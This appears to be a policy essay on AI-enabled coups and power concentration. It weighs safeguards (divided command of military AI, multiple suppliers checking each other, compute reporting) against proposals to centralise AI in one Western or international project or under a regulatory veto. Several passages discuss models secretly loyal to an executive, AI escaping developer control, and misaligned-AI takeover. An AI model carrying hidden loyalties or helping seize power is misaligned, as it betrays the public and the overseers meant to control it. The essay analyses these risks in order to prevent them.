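When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He described a coup as roughly two unlikely steps, each with a 40% chance, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher because either a company or a president could attempt one. He thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, where leaders already face few checks. Because he gives a similar probability to a takeover by misaligned AI, the figure is best read as a sign that he takes the two risks about equally seriously.

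### What the safeguards would change

Forethought proposes many safeguards, most of which limit authority over decisions. *Extreme power concentration* suggests another safeguard, building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

| Safeguard | What it spreads or limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Decision authority over the model's behaviour | Leaders can retrain it, and the law may be unclear |
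| Divide command of military AI among many officers | Decision authority over force | A leader may demand unified command in a crisis |
| Require several people to approve changes to a model, and audit the result | Decision authority inside the developer | Executives may demand exceptions |
| Protect whistleblowers and have AI report requests for help with a coup | Decision authority, by alerting people who can intervene | The people alerted need the power to act |
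| Buy military AI from several developers | Model access and each developer's authority over behaviour | All of them may accept the same president's orders |
| Share advanced AI with staff, auditors, legislators and courts | Model access | Some abilities are dangerous to share |
| Report who uses large amounts of compute, and require approval for the largest internal projects | Compute | Outsiders need to verify the reports |
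| Build data centres in several democracies | Compute | The chips may still belong to the same companies |

Training AI to follow the law is harder than it sounds. Filan pointed out that the American colonies broke the law when they left Britain. An army of perfectly law-abiding robots might have stopped them. Davidson agreed that an automated army will have some built-in answer to questions like whether California may secede, even if nobody deliberately chose it. If a court decided every unclear case, the judges could stage a coup themselves. Forethought tentatively suggests that the AI could predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, but thinks it more important to test the rules on a vast number of strange cases before deployment.

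Dividing command is probably the most valuable safeguard against singular loyalty, because it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. One version keeps the human chain of command and puts each junior officer in charge of a small group of robots, so a general who wanted to stage a coup would still have to persuade many officers. Another lets large groups of robots act together only if several people approve the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Forethought also suggests a hard-wired off-switch and a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. These arrangements would be much easier to agree on before a president commands such robots.

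Buying AI from several developers protects against secretly loyal systems because one developer's AI can check another's. Davidson gives the example of a robot that runs on OpenAI's system but that Anthropic's can shut down. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would now prevent that pairing. But having several suppliers does not protect against AI that is openly loyal to a president, because the president needs only one supplier to provide it.

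Sharing models with other institutions requires sharing compute too. Forethought notes that access can be nearly useless if a few groups control the chips needed to get the best results. If a legislature had the same model as OpenAI but a thousandth of its compute, it could run about 1,400 copies to OpenAI's 1.4 million, on the middle assumption above. That might be enough to check a budget or a legal opinion, but not to follow everything a million AI researchers were doing.

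A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some people would take power only if doing so were easy, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. It also argues that powerful people should support the safeguards because none of them knows who would win. *Extreme power concentration* warns that efforts to prevent a takeover could backfire. Stronger government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but may help a president who wants one, and loud warnings could persuade rivals to seize power first.

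Safeguards against coups would do much less about citizens' gradual loss of leverage, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule. *Position* proposes that governments tax AI use while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Such a tax could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the government depend on AI for its income, which is how the resource curse begins. Giving citizens their own shares in data centres and AI companies would keep some of that income from going to the government, although a government that no longer needed its citizens could still take the shares away.

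## Proposals to centralise AI on purpose

Most safeguards against an AI-enabled coup spread power over AI among more people. Some proposals deliberately concentrate it, because one AI project is easier to guard, inspect and slow down than twenty. The most ambitious would merge frontier AI development into one organisation. Others would leave the companies separate but give a government agency or a judge the power to stop them.

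The designs that merge development differ in what they concentrate.

| Design | Compute | Model access | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | One organisation has the chips for all frontier training | The public gets whatever the project chooses to sell | The project's leaders decide, closely tied to the US government |
| One project for pre-training only | One organisation has the chips for pre-training, and companies use others to adapt and run the models | Several companies adapt the models and compete to sell them | The project decides what to pre-train, and companies decide how their versions behave |
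| An international project | Half the chips are in the United States and half in other founding countries | Countries that follow the rules can buy the use of released models | The United States decides ordinary matters but needs other founders for major ones |

### One Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines how a full merger of Western AGI projects would affect racing, security and power.

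Companies that compete to release the best model have a reason to neglect safety, and merging them into one project would remove much of that reason. But teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow separate companies too. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible. Customers may also choose a safer model if they can tell which one it is.

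The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, so pooling Western chips could make the race less intense even though it would speed up the leader. Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the gain. At the end of 2025, the five developers it studied used 3.5 times as much compute combined as OpenAI alone, which equals about eight months of algorithmic progress at the rate Epoch found. The gain would come only once, and bureaucracy or a narrower range of ideas could cancel it out.

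Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by centralising its own development and trying harder to steal American weights. Pooling its companies' compute would help China less, because together they owned less than OpenAI used, although they could also rent chips abroad. Stealing weights doesn't require many chips. Politicians who had founded a project to beat China might also find it hard to pause, however large the lead.

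A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might start attacking it earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive. They see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, though they say they aren't experts on security.

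They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals best able to notice misconduct, such as building a secret loyalty into a model. The merged project would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best model, so it could keep that model to itself. A president could also work much more closely with one project than with five.

They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The project could have an independent board, limits on lobbying and a duty to sell access, but they ask what would stop it from ignoring these rules once it was powerful enough. Customers who were overcharged would have no rival to switch to, so they would depend on somebody enforcing the duty to sell.

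### The best case for a merger

Hadshar and Davidson list the assumptions that would change their minds about a merger, and together these make a good case for one. The assumptions are that only one project can be secure enough to keep its weights from being stolen, that regulation will fail to stop companies from racing, that China won't be able to speed up much, and that misaligned AI or stolen weapons technology is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a dictator is. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so someone who puts it at 50% could accept all their reasoning about power and still want a merger.

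The argument about racing grew stronger in 2026. Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company in that position can't safely give up six months by itself, but a single project could, at least if it were well ahead of China.

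But the same year also strengthened the argument about power. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its limits on military use, the company still had other customers, and courts could compare its conduct with that of its competitors. Staff of a merged project who objected to an order would have no equivalent employer to join, so they could not threaten to leave for one, as OpenAI's staff did in their dispute with the board in 2023.

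Some people support a merger because they think it will happen anyway and want to design it well. Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising costs could reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Governments can also work with several contractors, as they do for aircraft.

A leader could still pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. One proposed remedy is to make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If better algorithms alone raised effective compute sixfold a year, rivals would get models about 15 months behind the leader's. Open-weight models are already less than 15 months behind, so the rule would matter only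 if the leader's advantage grew a lot.

### Let one project pre-train and many companies sell

A commenter under the post suggested a compromise. One project would pre-train the models, test them for catastrophic risks and do only the further training it needed for that work. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models, build products, test them for particular uses and compete for customers. The project couldn't sell anything to the public or lobby politicians.

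This would separate control of pre-training compute from most control over access to models. A hospital that disliked one company's terms could go to another, and no single seller could decide how every chatbot talks about politics. Western developers would also stop racing to do larger pre-training runs.

The arrangement relies on pre-training being the dangerous step, which is less true than it was in 2024. Developers now get much of a model's capability from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. If the companies could do that training themselves, they would race one another at that stage instead. If the project alone could do it, the project would decide much more about how the models behave and what they can do.

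Sharing the weights would cause a similar problem. If every company had its own copy, a thief would need to break into only one of them, and much of the security advantage would disappear. If the project instead kept the weights and let companies fine-tune them on its servers, it could cut off a company at will, as any host can.

The project would also train AI agents to do AI research for its own use. Its staff could have a workforce that no company could buy, even if the project never sold a chatbot. If someone built a secret loyalty into the pre-trained model, every company's models might inherit it. Outside auditors with access to the training data could reduce that danger. The ban on other activities would also have to cover the project's leaders personally, or they could use its agents to advance their own political careers.

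### An international project with nine founders

The philosopher Will MacAskill designed a project for several governments in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He based it on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries set up a shared satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and ban all other frontier AI training in their territory.

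MacAskill divides the votes, the weights and the compute in different ways. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone, and every other country would have no voting power over them by Banzhaf's measure. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its specification, such as forbidding loyalty to one country or person.

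The United States could block any major decision, because the other members would have at most 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need the support of at least five other founders, so any four founders could stop it. But the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves out this requirement. Under that draft, the United States would need only another 15% or so of the total vote, which could come from countries that joined later.

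The list of major decisions also has a gap. It covers deployment but doesn't specifically mention using a new model inside the project for AI research. If that counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could start the most dangerous stage of development without any ally's agreement.

The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces and requires a set number of them to recover it. If six of nine pieces were required, no country could unlock the stored weights alone. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls a data centre running it might be able to copy them.

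Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, so even a small country could stop something it didn't have the votes to block. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this and mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

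Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if there is a serious possibility that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability would become powerful enough to effectively govern the world, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary arrangement. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country's votes should also be fixed in advance, since a country could otherwise win control by creating millions of digital citizens.

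The coalition's checks would be weakest against its largest member. The United States would have a majority of votes, half the chips and a much stronger army than the other founders, so a president who broke the treaty could keep much of the project. But the allies could stop supplying equipment such as ASML's chipmaking machines.

MacAskill tentatively thought that an international project was the best feasible option, but has since become more hesitant. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI research speeds up less dramatically and that ordinary commercial incentives are enough to get alignment solved. In that case, creating a monopoly would remove competition to prevent an emergency that would not have happened anyway.

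### Centralising only the power to stop

A government can slow AI development without owning or merging the companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a certain capability level is developed in a jurisdiction. A regulator could do this while the chips and models stayed with several companies.

American politicians and companies made several such proposals in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In October, Politico revealed a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. Amodei's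 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined broader legislation on 30 November.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from the company's actions | Yes, if Congress passes it, with civil or criminal penalties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of mass harm from one of three listed causes | Yes, if Congress passes it |
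| Amodei's plan | A government authority | Tests that show an unacceptable risk, or safety that falls short of the standard for the model's abilities | Not yet, because it is an outline for a law |
| White House accord | The company itself | Its own monitoring and an outside auditor's findings | No |

Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developers regularly and report any such risk within 72 hours. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as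 the fee didn't depend on the result.

The bill would protect companies against an official acting alone. It would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, even if the fee is fixed. The list of causes also leaves out deliberate abuse of power by the developer. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive would still be under its developer's control, so the court might have no grounds to stop it until it helped with one of the listed attacks.

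Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that, after safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

Amodei's November plan goes further. Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have access close to an employee's. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the authorities could block training, internal use or release through clearly defined procedures. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

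The plan's most unusual part is a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a developer could use a much stronger model to improve the next generation. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build its successor. Even if every other step took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial 26.

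Regulators would have to decide what counts as "much stronger". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and a developer releasing that often could divide one large improvement into several that each fell below the threshold. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that had completed a wait. But the developer wouldn't have to share the model during the wait, so its staff could still have exclusive access to it for other work.

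The accord asks companies to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and give a board committee oversight of the whole system. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single way to test models. An auditor can therefore tell the board that a model is unsafe but has no power to stop it.

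The six signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. On 3 December the White House gave the accord its first deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make broken commitments easier to see but don't create a penalty for them. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law, as Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports.

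In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that even mandatory versions of these checks would accomplish much, because an uncooperative company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. These problems are a good reason to give the regulator its own testers and the power to demand documents. The tests are still worth keeping, since a regulator that knew nothing about a model could only guess whether to stop it.

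### Would the largest companies write the rules?

Opponents of Amodei's plan suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase to describe the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

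There is some evidence for the concern that centralising AI could favour large companies. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House in August to settle how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law to coordinate on safety. Competitors who meet to agree on a safe pace could use the same meetings to protect their market shares.

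Companies can capture regulation by making it too weak to constrain them or too expensive for their competitors. Anthropic's bill looks more vulnerable to the first criticism, because its high threshold would leave developers free to do almost anything short of an imminent disaster. Rules that apply only above a certain size or capability can spare small companies most of the cost, and Amodei's rules are meant for companies at or near the frontier.

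His waiting period might even help competitors. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does, the leader would have to wait while rivals caught up. The best American developers are a few months apart, so 90 days could wipe out most of a lead.

### Who would hold the veto?

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this complaint hard to dismiss. An administration with a legal veto could delay a company it disliked while approving a model from one it favoured, or offer approval in return for a model that refused fewer requests.

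An official might also fail to use the veto when it is needed. Trump has called it a "hoax" that AI will take over and destroy the world. A commerce secretary who answers to a president with that view has little reason to suspend an American company's development over a warning about loss of control.

Anthropic's bill would help with the first problem by making officials present evidence to a judge before suspending a model, since a judge is harder to dismiss than an official. It would do little for the second, because a judge couldn't act until the Commerce Department asked. Congress could let an independent inspector bring cases too. For emergencies, it could allow a suspension of a few days while a judge considered the evidence.

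The government already has a partial veto. In June it used export controls to shut down Fable 5 within a day. A law that set a clear standard, required officials to publish their reasons and gave a right of appeal could therefore restrain officials as well as companies, if it also limited the government's existing powers. Otherwise an official who expected to lose in court could use export controls again.

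### Would slowing down weaken defence?

People use AI to find software flaws, develop vaccines and study other AI systems, so delaying better models could delay protection too. The loss would be worse if other countries didn't wait. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a 90-day delay could use up a quarter to half of that lead.

His waiting period would be less of a setback than this comparison suggests, since it restricts only research that makes the next model more capable. Anthropic's trial lets staff use the new model for safety and security work in the meantime. But the line between safety and capability research will be hard to enforce, because a tool that finds errors in training code can make a model both safer and more capable.

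Amodei would also try to slow China's AI development. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes his call for tighter export controls, a block on remote access to data centres, better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. These measures would concentrate compute and model access internationally so that American companies could go slower. They could also give China another reason to race, which would make the agreements Amodei wants with China harder to reach.

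The introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* suggests that a slowdown could buy time to improve alignment and security around biology laboratories. A slowdown is worthwhile only if somebody uses that time. A 90-day wait in which evaluators can't see the model and nobody improves the defences has almost the same drawbacks as one that is used well, but very little benefit.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks it infeasible, doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. The last reason matters most, because if companies can't build it safely, studying each model for three months would only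 delay a disaster. A ban would require a much stronger power to stop development, including inspections of anyone with enough chips to break it.

### Fewer holders, easier supervision

A regulator can put good inspectors in three companies much more easily than in 300, and once a dangerous model is available for download, the regulator can't inspect most of the people who have it. But if only one organisation has the model, no one else can match the power of whoever takes control of that organisation.

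A toy calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each holder of a powerful model has a 5% chance of leaking it or causing a disaster with it, and a group trying to seize power has a 20% chance of capturing any given holder. Assume all these chances are independent.

| Holders | Chance that at least one leaks or causes a disaster | Chance that the group captures them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
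| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 26% | less than 0.01% |

If the two outcomes were equally bad, two holders would be safest, and three would be nearly as safe. In the discussion under Hadshar and Davidson's post, one participant also thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. The best number depends entirely on the invented percentages, but it can fall between one and as many as possible.

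The assumption of independence is the least realistic part. A president who can command one American company may be able to command six, so adding companies in the same country protects people much better from a chief executive than from the president. Putting some holders under other governments would protect them better from the president. Leaks aren't independent either, because one flaw in widely used software could expose every company's weights.

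Giving one office a veto over AI development lets several companies keep their own chips and models under a single supervisor, but it may not avoid the trade-off. An official who captured the office would not control a model, but could create a single project without proposing a merger by blocking every developer except a favoured one. A law that lets someone stop AI development should therefore apply the same standard to every developer, make each order expire unless a court renews it, and let the blocked company's competitors see the reasons.
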